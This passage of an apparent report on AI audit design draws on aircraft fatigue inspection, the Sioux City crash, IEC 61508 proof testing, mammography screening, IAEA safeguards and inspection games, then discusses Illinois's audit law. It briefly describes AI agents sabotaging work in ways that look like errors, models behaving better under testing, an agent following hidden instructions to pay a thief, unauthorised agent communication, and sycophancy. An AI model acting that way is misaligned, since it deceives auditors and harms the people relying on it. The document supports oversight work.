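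Corrosion and accidental damage are harder to predict than crack growth, so for these the FAA relies mainly on comparison with inspections that worked on earlier aircraft. A review board usually makes the comparison before a new model enters service. An airline can later ask the FAA to approve a different schedule if its own experience supports one. AI audit intervals are currently set by the same kind of judgement, but the record of past audits is much shorter.

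The schedule also has an end point, because in an old aircraft many small cracks can form along a row of rivets and weaken the structure, although each starts out too small to find reliably. Every new airliner design has a *limit of validity*, the number of flights or hours up to which the engineering evidence supports the maintenance programme. Airlines may not fly an aircraft beyond it unless the FAA approves an extension. While the full-scale fatigue test is still running, the limit is half the number of flights simulated so far, so after 40,000 simulated flights, no aircraft of that model may make more than 20,000 real ones.

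### United Airlines Flight 232

On 19 July 1989, a United Airlines DC-10 was flying from Denver to Chicago with 296 people on board when the front fan disk of its tail engine broke apart. The failure disabled all three hydraulic systems that moved the flight controls. The crew steered by changing the thrust of the two remaining engines, but the aircraft crashed as they tried to land at Sioux City, Iowa. The official count was 111 deaths, and another passenger died of his injuries 31 days later.

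The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *United Airlines Flight 232, McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10* (1990), traces the failure to the manufacture of the disk in 1971. A small region of the titanium had absorbed too much nitrogen and become brittle. This brittle region left a cavity about 0.055 inches wide on the disk's inner surface, and a crack began to grow from there early in the disk's life.

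Manufacturers had inspected the metal four times before the disk entered service. One inspection was an acid etch, which makes abnormal metal visible on the surface. General Electric, the engine's maker, etched the disk before cutting it to its final shape, so the inspectors examined metal that machinists later removed. The NTSB concluded that an etch of the finished disk would have revealed the flaw.

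The disk then passed six inspections in 17 years of service. Each time, inspectors coated it with a fluorescent oil that seeps into cracks, removed the excess and applied a powder that draws the oil back out. They then looked for glowing lines under ultraviolet light. At the last inspection, in early 1988, the crack was almost half an inch long, so inspectors should have had a very good chance of noticing it. They missed it, and the disk broke 760 flights later.

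Investigators found chemicals from the inspection oil inside the crack, so the oil had reached the defect and the inspection failed at a later step. At United, the disk hung from a cable that ran through its centre and hid part of the inner surface, so the inspector had to keep turning it. He may not have turned it far enough, or loose powder may have covered the crack. He may also have given that area only a quick look, since inspectors rarely found anything there. Inspectors mostly worked alone, with little supervision and no second person to check their work.

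General Electric's calculations suggest that the crack was large enough to find at several earlier inspections, though the unusual metal around it may have made it harder to see. The inspections all used the same method, and each time the inspectors probably didn't much expect to find a crack in that area, so their misses may have been related. If three inspections had each had an independent 90% chance of finding the crack, all three would have missed it only once in a thousand cases. One accident isn't enough to measure how strongly the misses were correlated, since investigators examined this disk because inspectors had missed its crack.

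The inspection schedule was also weak. General Electric had calculated that a flawless disk would last at least 54,000 flights without cracking, and the FAA divided this by three to set a life limit of 18,000. The disk failed after 15,503. Because the calculation assumed flawless metal, nobody had based an inspection interval on how fast a crack would grow. Mechanics inspected a disk when they had taken the fan apart, about every 2,500 flights on average. This disk went six years between its last two inspections.

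The NTSB said the probable cause of the crash was United's failure to give enough consideration to the limits of human inspectors. Board member Jim Burnett dissented. He listed the defective disk as the first cause, then United's failure to find the crack and an aircraft design that left the hydraulics exposed to engine fragments. His list is a reminder to audit designers that better inspection was only one of several ways to prevent the crash.

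### What changed after the accident

General Electric recalled the six disks still in service that came from the same block of titanium and found a similar brittle region in one. For the other disks made by the same process, the company and the FAA combined a quick inspection with a thorough one. Mechanics could do the quick ultrasonic inspection with the engine still on the aircraft. The largest group, 213 disks, had to have this quick inspection at least every 500 flights until the airline could take the engine apart and inspect the disk in a tank of liquid.

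The quick inspection could find a crack of 0.2 inches at the most highly stressed corner of the disk. General Electric estimated that a disk with such a crack would fail in about 650 flights, so inspecting every 500 flights guaranteed one inspection before failure but usually not two. If each inspection independently found 90% of such cracks, about 7% would be missed before the disk failed. Inspecting every 325 flights, half the estimated time to failure, would have reduced that to 1%. The longer interval was easier to defend as a temporary measure, since the thorough inspection was due by the end of 1990.

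The thorough inspection could find a 0.1-inch crack, which would take about 1,500 flights to become critical. General Electric said it would replace the disks before then. It also added an inspection with electric currents, which finds smaller surface cracks, whenever mechanics separate a disk from the fan. The NTSB asked the FAA to base inspection intervals for critical engine parts on crack growth, as it already did for aircraft structures, and to encourage a "second set of eyes" on the most important inspections.

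Penetrant inspection failed again seven years after Sioux City. NTSB's *Uncontained Engine Failure, Delta Air Lines Flight 1288* (1998) describes how part of an MD-88's engine broke up as the aircraft began its take-off from Pensacola, Florida. Debris killed two passengers, and the NTSB blamed an inspection that had missed a detectable crack. Inspectors had used a different method, a heat scan, on the fan blades of the engine that failed on United Airlines Flight 1175 in 2018. According to the NTSB (2021), scans in 2010 and 2015 both showed a mark where a blade later cracked through. The inspector in 2015 attributed the mark to paint, so a third scan interpreted the same way might have added very little.

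### Hidden failures in shutdown systems

A chemical plant may have a valve that cuts off the supply to a tank if the pressure gets too high. The valve may not need to close for years. If it jams open, the plant runs as usual and nobody notices until the pressure rises. Engineers call this a *hidden failure*, and they look for it with a *proof test*, in which a technician makes the system act as it would in an emergency.

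The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, and its IEC 61511 covers those in process plants such as refineries. For equipment expected to act no more than once a year, both standards use the *average probability of failure on demand*, the chance that the equipment fails when it is needed.

Suppose hidden failures occur at a rate λ per hour and technicians test the valve every T hours. Just after a successful test, the chance that the valve has failed is zero. It rises to about λT just before the next test, so on average

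probability of failure on demand ≈ λT/2

This is the same delay-time reasoning used for audits, since a failure that a perfect test would reveal goes undetected for half the test interval (T/2) on average. With two failures per million hours and yearly tests (every 8,760 hours), the average probability that the system fails when needed is about 0.0088. The standards group these probabilities into ranges called *safety integrity levels*.

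| Safety integrity level | Average probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 |

The valve just reaches level 2. If the pressure rises dangerously once every ten years, the valve will fail to stop it about once every 1,100 years. Engineers can also calculate the test interval from the risk they will accept. If the plant needs a failure probability of 0.005, then T = 2 × 0.005/λ, or 5,000 hours, so technicians must test the valve about every seven months.

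### Tests that miss some failures

A proof test may not reveal every failure. A technician who closes the valve partway learns that it moves, but does not learn whether it seals. The share of hidden failures that a test can reveal is its *coverage*, c. The rest persist until an overhaul or replacement after a longer time L, so

probability of failure on demand ≈ cλT/2 + (1 − c)λL/2

With 90% coverage and an overhaul every ten years, the first term is 0.0079 and the second is 0.0088. The total is about 0.017, so the valve drops to level 1. The 10% of failures that the test can't reveal contribute more to this total than the other 90%. Testing every six months instead of every year lowers the total only to 0.013. Keeping yearly tests but raising coverage to 99% lowers it to 0.0096, which is enough to restore level 2.

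The formula assumes that the test misses the same kinds of failure every time. If each yearly test instead had an independent 90% chance of finding any failure, the formula for the average time to detection would give 0.011. A designer who measures a 90% detection rate for an AI audit therefore needs to know whether repeated audits would miss the same kinds of defect or have a fresh chance of finding each one.

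The risk also changes between overhauls. With 90% coverage, the chance that the valve has failed is close to zero just after an overhaul but about 3.3% just before the next one, twice the average. IEC 61511 requires plant operators to compare the failures they find with the rates they assumed, and to reconsider the test interval as records build up.

### Spare valves and staggered tests

A plant can fit two valves in a row, so that either can stop the flow. If their failures are unrelated and technicians test both on the same day each year, the probability that neither works is (λT)²/3, or about 0.0001. This figure is much too low if the same dirt can jam both valves. The standards therefore account for common causes, often by assuming that a fraction β of failures disables both valves at once. IEC 61508 includes a checklist for choosing β, which covers factors such as physical separation,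 different designs and maintenance procedures. For sensors and valves, it gives values between about 1% and 10%.

Technicians can also test each valve yearly but stagger the tests six months apart. The table uses the same failure rate as before and assumes the tests reveal every failure.

| Arrangement | Failures unrelated | β = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| One valve | 0.0088 | 0.0088 |
| Two valves, tested on the same day | 0.00010 | 0.00096 |
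| Two valves, tested six months apart | 0.00006 | 0.00049 |

If 10% of valve failures have a common cause (β = 10%), common causes account for more than 90% of the risk from two valves tested together. Staggering the tests halves the total risk, because technicians then have a chance to discover a common cause every six months. This works only if the technician who finds one valve jammed checks the other immediately. Staggering also makes it less likely that a tired technician will reassemble both valves wrongly.

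Staggering can also help AI audits, at no extra cost. Suppose two firms each audit the invoice agent once a year, and each audit has a 58% chance of finding a given defect (p = 0.58), regardless of whether the other firm misses it. A new defect lasts 8.6 months on average before one of the firms finds it if they audit in the same week, and 7.3 months if they audit six months apart.

### What AI auditors would need to make the same calculations

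Engineers can calculate these intervals because they have measurements that AI auditors mostly lack.

| Needed for the calculation | Aircraft structure | Shutdown valve | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| How faults develop | Measured rates of crack growth | Failure rates from plant records | No known rule; one update can introduce a complete fault |
| A stable design | Often the same for decades | Usually the same for years | The model can change within weeks |
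| Many similar units | Fleets of one model | Large numbers of one type | Many copies of a few models |
| Detection rate | Trials on parts with known cracks | Estimated test coverage | A few trials, mostly with planted defects |

The missing growth rate is the most serious of these gaps. A crack must reach 8 mm before it reaches 64 mm, so an inspector who can find the smaller crack has time to prevent the larger one. An AI agent can make a big mistake without making a small one first. If an update lets the invoice agent follow hidden instructions, its first visible failure may be a payment to a thief. An outside tester could then have almost no time to detect the defect before it causes harm, however frequent the audits are.

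When a thousand companies run the same AI agent, auditors get plenty of data on how often its faults cause trouble, but much less on how often a new model will have a fault, because all thousand copies share one design. However, a defect that an auditor finds in one copy is probably in all of them, so finding it can protect every customer.

That works only if somebody knows which customers have which version. General Electric had trouble with this after the Sioux City crash because its records listed two disks with the same serial number and gave conflicting origins for the metal. The company later ordered inspections of every disk from the same forging supplier, partly because of doubts about the records. An AI provider that does not label its model versions would face the same problem after an incident.

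The table also describes aviation's best practice, which the industry has not always met. When the NTSB reported in 1990, an industry group was still discussing a programme to measure detection rates for existing engine inspection methods. Engineers understood how cracks grow in titanium, but General Electric calculated service life by assuming the metal had no flaws from which cracks could grow. An AI audit regime could make the same error if it applied a precise formula without testing its assumption about which defects exist.

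### How the standards treat software

Modern shutdown systems depend on software, which also violates most of the calculation's assumptions. A programming mistake is present from the day of installation rather than developing with age, so λT/2 does not describe it. If a yearly proof test misses the mistake once, it will miss it every year that it uses the same inputs. Two controllers running the same program will produce the same error at the same time.

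IEC 61508 calls these *systematic failures* and does not assign them a failure rate. It sets out methods for specifying, writing and testing software, with stricter demands at higher safety integrity levels. Assessors must also be more independent when a failure would be more serious, and in the most serious cases they must come from a separate organisation. Before changing the software, engineers must work out which parts the change could affect, and afterwards they must repeat the relevant checks. The 2010 edition advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults in systems at safety integrity level 2 or above.

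Developers can follow the methods for level 2 without measuring whether the software fails on less than 1% of demands. By the rule of three, supporting that claim with 95% confidence takes about 300 realistic demands without a failure. IEC 61508 accepts this kind of statistical argument for existing software only if the software and its conditions of use have stayed the same, so an AI system that changes every week would rarely qualify.

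IEC 61511 also limits how much a plant can rely on systems that have not met the standard. Engineers may not claim that a plant's ordinary control system reduces risk by more than a factor of ten, even if it prevents many accidents. The shutdown system must be separate enough that a fault in the controls does not disable it too.

A company could treat the invoice agent as the control system and put a simple safeguard outside it. For example, the short program that looks for two payments against one invoice number could block the second payment. Like the valve, that program can fail silently, but it is stable, and an auditor can test it easily by submitting a known duplicate. If such programs fail silently once every 50 months on average, this one would be out of action about 1% of the time with monthly tests and 11% with yearly tests.

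## How cancer screening and nuclear safeguards schedule repeated checks

Aircraft inspectors look for cracks that grow at roughly known rates and that nobody is trying to hide. Doctors who screen for cancer look for tumours that may take many years or only a few months to cause symptoms. Nuclear inspectors check governments that may be hiding material.

### Tumours that grow at different speeds

A cancer's *sojourn time*, or detection window, is the period when a test could find it but it has not yet caused symptoms. A test's *sensitivity* is the share of detectable cancers it finds. An *interval cancer* is one that doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening.

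Suppose women have a mammogram (a breast X-ray) every two years. A tumour with a sojourn time of six years is detectable at three screenings. If each has an independent 70% chance of finding it, all three miss it only 2.7% of the time. A tumour with a sojourn time of six months has a 25% chance of being detectable at even one screening, however good the test is. Extra screenings also do little to find a tumour that dense breast tissue hides every time.

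Researchers often assume that sojourn times follow an exponential distribution, in which many are short and a few are very long. With a mean sojourn time of m years, a test sensitivity of S and a screening every T years, the share of cancers that the whole programme finds before symptoms is

programme sensitivity = S × (m/T) × (1 − e^(−T/m)) / [1 − (1 − S) × e^(−T/m)]

The term (m/T) × (1 − e^(−T/m)) is the chance that a cancer is still free of symptoms at the first screening after it becomes detectable. The denominator adds the cancers that a later screening catches. The table assumes that each mammogram finds 90% of detectable cancers and that misses are independent.

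| Time between screenings | Mean sojourn time 2 years | Mean sojourn time 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 75% | 86% |
| 2 years | 59% | 75% |
| 3 years | 48% | 66% |

For a given test, programme sensitivity depends only on the ratio of the screening interval T to the mean sojourn time m, so women whose tumours develop twice as fast need screening twice as often for the same result. With a mean sojourn time of two years and screening every two years, a perfect test would raise programme sensitivity from 59% to 63%, while screening every year with the existing test would raise it to 75%.

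Such figures shaped Sweden's breast screening schedule. In the Swedish Two-County trial, which began in 1977, doctors screened women in their forties about every two years and older women about every 33 months. Interval cancers were a bigger problem in the younger group. Estimates from the trial put the mean sojourn time at roughly two years for women in their forties and four years for women in their sixties, and the investigators argued for shorter intervals for younger women. Sweden now invites women between 40 and 74 every 18 to 24 months. In the formula, shortening the interval from 24 to 18 months raises programme sensitivity for the younger group from 59% to 66%. England invites women every three years, starting at about age 50.

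More frequent screening produces more false alarms. If 1.5% of healthy women get a false alarm at each screening, and false alarms are independent, a woman screened every two years from 40 to 74 has a 24% chance of at least one. With yearly screening, the chance is 41%.

### Two radiologists and one mammogram

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram, but a shortage of specialists makes this hard to sustain in several countries (*Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*). In Germany, the two radiologists read independently, and doubtful cases may go to a consensus conference (*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). An alarm from one reader therefore leads to a discussion instead of an automatic recall, which avoids some of the false alarms that a second reader would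 otherwise add.

Even so, *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the German programme found only about 70% to 72% of cancers between 2011 and 2016. Double reading therefore leaves a large number of interval cancers. Because every mammogram had two readers, the figure does not show how much the second radiologist contributed.

### The MASAI trial

The MASAI trial in Sweden tested whether AI could do part of the second reader's work. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. The AI gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas.

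*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The detection rates in the table's first row come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel.

| Result | Two radiologists | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
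| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Sensitivity | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI support also cut the number of readings by 44%. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which doctors called back 2.2% of women in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group for further tests.

The trial's main aim was to show that AI support would not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. It met this aim, as the ratio of the rate with AI support to the rate without it was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. It did not show that AI support lowers the rate. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the difference as 0.21 fewer cases per 1,000 women, with a confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. The AI group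 had fewer interval cancers of the more worrying kinds, such as invasive ones (75 against 89), but Gommers and colleagues report these counts only descriptively.

The rise in sensitivity is statistically clearer but harder to interpret. Sensitivity here is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening. AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.21 per 1,000. Even if interval cancers had not fallen, the extra findings would have raised sensitivity to about 78%. Most of the additional cancers would therefore probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Some would have become dangerous later, and others might never have. The expert panel thinks the benefit is real because most of the additional cancers were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

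An AI audit could produce a similar pattern. A new method that reports many more defects would have a higher detection rate, but the designer should also check whether the number of defects that cause trouble between audits has fallen.

### Which cancers the readers could have seen

An interval cancer may be a tumour that the readers overlooked, or one that was invisible at the time. Radiologists look again at the earlier mammogram to tell which it was. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 119 interval cancers from a Swiss programme. The radiologists could see signs of cancer on the earlier image in 31% of cases. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* reviewed 46 cases from a programme that used three-dimensional mammography. It classed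 17% as clear misses and another 22% as showing small but significant signs.

These shares allow a rough estimate of how often two radiologists find visible tumours. If 31% of the 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women in MASAI's standard group were visible at screening, the radiologists missed about 0.55 visible cancers per 1,000 and found 5.0. That is a detection rate of 90%, compared with 74% when every interval cancer counts as a miss. If the visible share was 17% or 39%, the rate is 94% or 88%. The true rate is probably lower, because the calculation leaves out missed tumours that caused no symptoms before the next screening.

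Reading mammograms more accurately can reduce the number of overlooked tumours, but only screening more often or using a different test, such as an MRI scan, can find those that a mammogram does not show.

### What a different kind of reader adds

MASAI does not report how strongly the misses of radiologists and AI are correlated. It changed several things at once, including the number of readers and the information they had. The radiologists also used the AI's output, so their readings were not independent of it. The trial's more limited lesson for audits is that concentrating human effort where an automated check raises suspicion can do at least as well as giving every case the same two readers.

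In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score passed a set threshold, the case went to a consensus conference even when neither radiologist had flagged it. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, this arrangement was better than conventional double reading. An AI reader can therefore find some cancers that two people miss.

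However, AI and radiologists also tend to miss the same cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of one AI product. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1% with the older version. The share for interval cancers stayed at about 45%. Some of those tumours were probably invisible to any reader, so shared mistakes probably explain only part of the gap. But a designer who tested the two versions only on cancers that radiologists had found would have wrongly expected the newer one to catch more of the cancers that radiologists had missed.

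### Setting a target for nuclear inspectors

Most countries without nuclear weapons have agreed to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. These checks are called *safeguards*. Inspectors compare a country's records with the material in its plants and storage sites, and look for signs that somebody has taken some of it.

To plan inspections, the agency has to decide how large a loss matters and how quickly it must detect one. A *significant quantity* is roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. *Conversion time* is the time needed to turn the material into metal parts for a weapon, assuming the necessary plants already exist and work. The table gives values from the IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary, except for the last column, which comes from the 2001 edition. That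 edition set longer limits for countries where the agency had found no sign of undeclared activity.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Goal for detecting a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| Pure plutonium compounds | 8 kg | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

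The goals roughly follow the conversion times, but the goal for plutonium metal is much too long. A government that removed the metal the day after a monthly inspection could finish making the weapon parts about three weeks before the inspectors returned. Someone who knows the inspection dates can choose the worst moment in this way, whereas an accidental defect would arise at a random point between inspections.

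The agency also sets a target for the chance of detecting a loss. The 2022 glossary lists 20%, 50% and 90% as common levels for sampling. The agency typically sets the false-alarm rate at about 1%, because falsely accusing a country of diverting nuclear material can do serious political damage.

### How many items to check

Suppose a store holds 100 cans, each with 1.6 kg of plutonium. Somebody who wants 8 kg has to empty at least five. If inspectors open n cans at random, they miss any given empty can with probability 1 − n/100. They miss all five with probability of about (1 − n/100)^5, if the misses are treated as independent.

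In general, let N be the number of items, d the number altered and b the accepted chance of missing all of them. Setting (1 − n/N)^d equal to b and solving for n gives the IAEA's formula:

n = N × (1 − b^(1/d)), rounded up

If five of 100 cans are empty and b = 0.1, the inspectors must open 37. The exact calculation, which accounts for inspectors not opening the same can twice, gives a 9.3% chance of missing all five.

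An inspector may open an altered can and fail to see that something is wrong. The IAEA therefore multiplies the chance of selecting an altered item by the chance of identifying it. Similarly, an AI auditor has to trigger a fault and then recognise it. If an inspector independently recognises each altered can only 70% of the time, checking 37 cans detects the loss about 78% of the time instead of 90%.

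A thief could also take a tenth of the plutonium from each of 50 cans. A random sample would then almost certainly include some of those cans, and checking just five would give a 90% chance of including at least one, but inspectors would need precise measurements to notice the 0.16 kg missing from each. They therefore combine many quick checks, which reveal empty cans, with a few precise ones. Repeating a measurement reduces random error, but if the scale is inaccurate, every repeat can miss the same loss.

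The formula shows why a small sample is likely to miss a few altered records. Suppose the supplier of the invoice agent falsifies five of the 10,000 payment records it gives auditors. The auditors would have to compare about 3,700 with the bank's records for a 90% chance of finding at least one falsified record. If the supplier had falsified 50, about 450 would be enough. A program can easily compare all 10,000, so the auditors should check every record if the bank will provide its own.

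### Losses that look like measurement error

Powders and liquids are harder to count than cans. For these, inspectors calculate the *material unaccounted for*:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Measurement errors can make nuclear material seem to be missing even when nobody has taken any. If the combined errors at a large plant have a standard deviation of 5 kg, keeping the false-alarm rate at 1% means inspectors raise an alarm only when more than about 11.6 kg seems to be missing. If somebody takes 8 kg, the alarm sounds only 23% of the time. Reducing the standard deviation to 2 kg would raise the chance of detection to about 95% at the same false-alarm rate.

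Auditors face the same problem with an AI agent that occasionally sabotages its work in ways that look like ordinary mistakes. The sabotage raises the agent's error rate, but perhaps by less than the rate normally varies from month to month. In that case, measuring the error rate more precisely, or checking directly how each mistake arose, may help more than another audit of the same kind.

### Schedules that discourage cheating

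*Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) treats inspection as a contest between an inspector and a party that may gain by breaking the rules. Ideally, the inspection schedule makes that party choose to comply. Because the schedule is meant to deter violations as well as detect them, it must also account for the party's possible gains and penalties.

Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, work out when compliance pays. Suppose a company gains £100,000 for every month that a forbidden practice goes unnoticed, and loses £500,000 when an inspector discovers it. The company will comply only if it expects discovery in less than five months. In general, with a gain of d per month and a penalty of b,

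expected time to detection < b / d

An inspection at the end of each year always finds the practice, and the inspector can afford one more visit during the year. If that visit always comes after six months, the company can start just after an inspection, gain £600,000 and still come out £100,000 ahead. A random date changes the calculation. The best choice is

date of visit in months = 12 × (1 − e^(−U))

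where U is a random number between 0 and 1. The visit then falls somewhere in the first 7.6 months. A company that starts cheating in January has to wait an average of 4.4 months for the visit. One that starts just after 7.6 months has 4.4 months left before the year-end inspection. Every starting date in between gives the same average, and later ones give less. The company now expects to gain about £440,000 and lose £500,000, so it complies.

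This schedule does not depend on the size of the gain or the penalty, which the inspector can seldom estimate well, but it assumes that the company decides in advance when to start cheating. In practice, a company knows when an inspector has visited, so it can wait for the visit and start cheating the next day. Avenhaus and Krieger show that one extra visit then cannot reduce the expected time to detection below half the period. Half the period is six months in this example, so the company can again expect to gain from cheating.

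In *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), von Stengel considers how to spread a limited number of visits when the inspected party can count them. If there is one visit for two months, and the penalty for being caught equals the gain from cheating once, the inspector should visit in the first month with a probability of one third. If the inspector commits to these odds in advance, the inspected party complies until the visit takes place, but can then cheat safely until the end of the second month. A regulator can avoid this by leaving the total number of visits open, so that no company can be sure it has seen the last one.

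The IAEA uses unpredictability in several ways. It normally gives at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection at plants with plutonium or more highly enriched uranium, and at least a week elsewhere, but it can make some inspections with no notice. It may also inspect several sites at once, since a country could otherwise move borrowed material between them and have inspectors count it twice. At fuel factories, operators send their production figures to a "mailbox" almost as soon as they have them. Inspectors then arrive at random and at short notice to compare the figures with the material, so operators have to commit to their figures before they know which ones will be checked.

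A single target for detection probability is hard to justify when the parties being inspected have unequal incentives to cheat. Avenhaus and Krieger recount that IAEA administrators wanted to treat detection probability as a purely technical quantity, even for countries with very different reasons to cheat. The statistician Carl Bennett objected that they wanted a "technical solution of a political problem". A 50% chance of detection may deter a company with little to gain from cheating, but not one that expects to win a large market by it.

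### Iraq's undeclared programme

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly checked the nuclear fuel that Iraq had declared at its Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad. After the Gulf War that year, inspectors with much wider powers found that Iraq had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons, with some of the work done at Tuwaitha.

More frequent inspections of the declared fuel would not have helped much. Under the standard agreement, inspectors on routine visits could go only to agreed "strategic points" and see the records kept for them. In the sampling formula, N counts only the items that inspectors know about, so if a government leaves a building off the list, they have no chance of selecting anything inside it, even if they open every can in the declared store. The agency could request special inspections elsewhere, but only after consulting the government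 concerned.

In 1993 the IAEA began a reform called Programme 93+2. Until then inspectors had mainly checked whether a country's declarations were correct, but under the reform they also checked whether the declarations were complete. They began to wipe surfaces for tiny particles that could reveal undeclared work. In 1997 the agency adopted a model for an additional agreement that gives it more information and access to more places. It also began to assess each country's nuclear activities as a whole instead of one plant at a time.

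If a country has accepted the additional agreement and the agency finds no sign of undeclared activity, the agency can state that all of the country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It may then reduce some routine inspections. This conclusion is broader than the old one but harder to quantify. Inspectors can calculate their chance of finding five empty cans among 100, but they have no similar formula for their chance of finding a secret building.

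### What AI auditors can borrow

AI auditors can easily copy cancer programmes' reviews of old mammograms. When a defect surfaces between audits, an auditor who kept full records can reopen the evidence from the previous audit. If the invoice agent pays twice, for example, the old test records may contain a double payment that nobody noticed, and the remedy is to read the records more carefully. The tests may never have left a job idle for an hour, which is what triggers the fault, and the remedy is to change the tests. Or the version tested may not have had the fault, and the remedy is to audit more often.

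The IAEA's mailbox would also work for AI systems. A company could send an outside body a daily record of the model version, its settings and the number of jobs it handled. An auditor arriving later on a random date could check that the system under test was the one customers had been using. This would expose a company that substituted a safer version for the audit, but not a model that detects tests and behaves better in them.

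The lesson from Iraq applies to choosing which AI systems to audit. If a company decides which agents to declare, auditors need other evidence of what it runs, such as its bills for computing power or its customers' records.

Other parts of these regimes do not carry over to AI audits. Researchers can estimate how long a tumour is detectable before it causes symptoms because thousands of women develop separate tumours, while copies of an AI agent share the same faults. A theft of plutonium leaves a gap in the accounts, but somebody can copy a model without anything going missing. Most AI defects also have no agreed equivalent of the 8 kg of plutonium that safeguards are designed to detect, so a designer can't calculate how many altered records or harmful answers an audit must be able to find.

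Deterrence works only against faults that somebody knows about and could correct or disclose. The threat of a penalty cannot make the supplier of the invoice agent repair an idle-job fault it has never noticed. Random audit dates make known faults harder to hide but unnoticed faults more likely to be missed, so one audit on a random date in each quarter is a reasonable compromise.

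## What current and proposed AI audit rules could detect

Illinois will require yearly audits of the largest AI developers from 2028, and California is setting up a register of the firms allowed to audit AI companies. Neither state sets a share of defects that auditors must find. Both direct auditors to examine mainly a company's procedures, so how often auditors find faults in AI systems is weak evidence of how well these audits will work.

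### Auditing the system and auditing the company's promises

A *system audit* looks for defects in an AI system, while a *compliance audit* checks whether a company has followed the law and its own policies. A company can pass a compliance audit even if its system has a serious defect.

Suppose the supplier of the invoice agent has a written policy of running 500 sample jobs before each release and having a manager sign the results. A compliance auditor finds every signature in the records and correctly concludes that the supplier followed its policy, so the supplier passes. The agent still has the idle-job fault, which the audit could not have found because none of the 500 jobs sits idle. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update, which passed the company's usual checks, might have passed a compliance audit too.

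Compliance audits can also find problems that no test of the model would reveal. An auditor who interviewed staff at OpenAI and followed a few incident reports through the company might have found that news of the agents' unauthorised communication was not reaching the leaders who needed it.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the company as a whole, because an audit can be right about the part it examined and wrong about the company's overall risk. They describe four ways this happens:

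- The auditor examines the public product while the company runs a riskier internal version.
- The company changes a filter or adds a tool after the audit.
- Components that are safe separately become unsafe when engineers combine them.
- The public service is well protected, but a thief can still reach the stored model weights.

In each case the detection probability for the real problem is close to zero, however carefully the auditor examines the chosen part.

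### Illinois: a yearly compliance audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 in July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the law goes further than the California and New York laws on large AI developers because it requires them to hire an outside auditor. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start a year later.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies its audit requirement to companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve expert-level help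 with certain weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime by an unsupervised model, or a model escaping control, so the definition excludes duplicate payments by an invoice agent.

The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with this part of the Act, describe material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. In the framework, the developer must explain how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. The yearly auditor may therefore confirm that someone else tested the system, but does not have to test it. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the yearly audit a "compliance audit".

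Auditors get access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The Act does not mention access to the models. The developer may require auditors to read material on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking, which could make it hard for a later auditor to learn what an earlier one overlooked.

Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and the audit provisions don't prevent it from hiring the same firm every year. If that firm keeps the same methods, it will tend to miss the same defects.

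A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model and must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, but no event triggers an extra audit. Gomez and colleagues cite a pace of one major model every 110 days, at which a developer could release three between audits.

### California: rules for auditors, but no required audit

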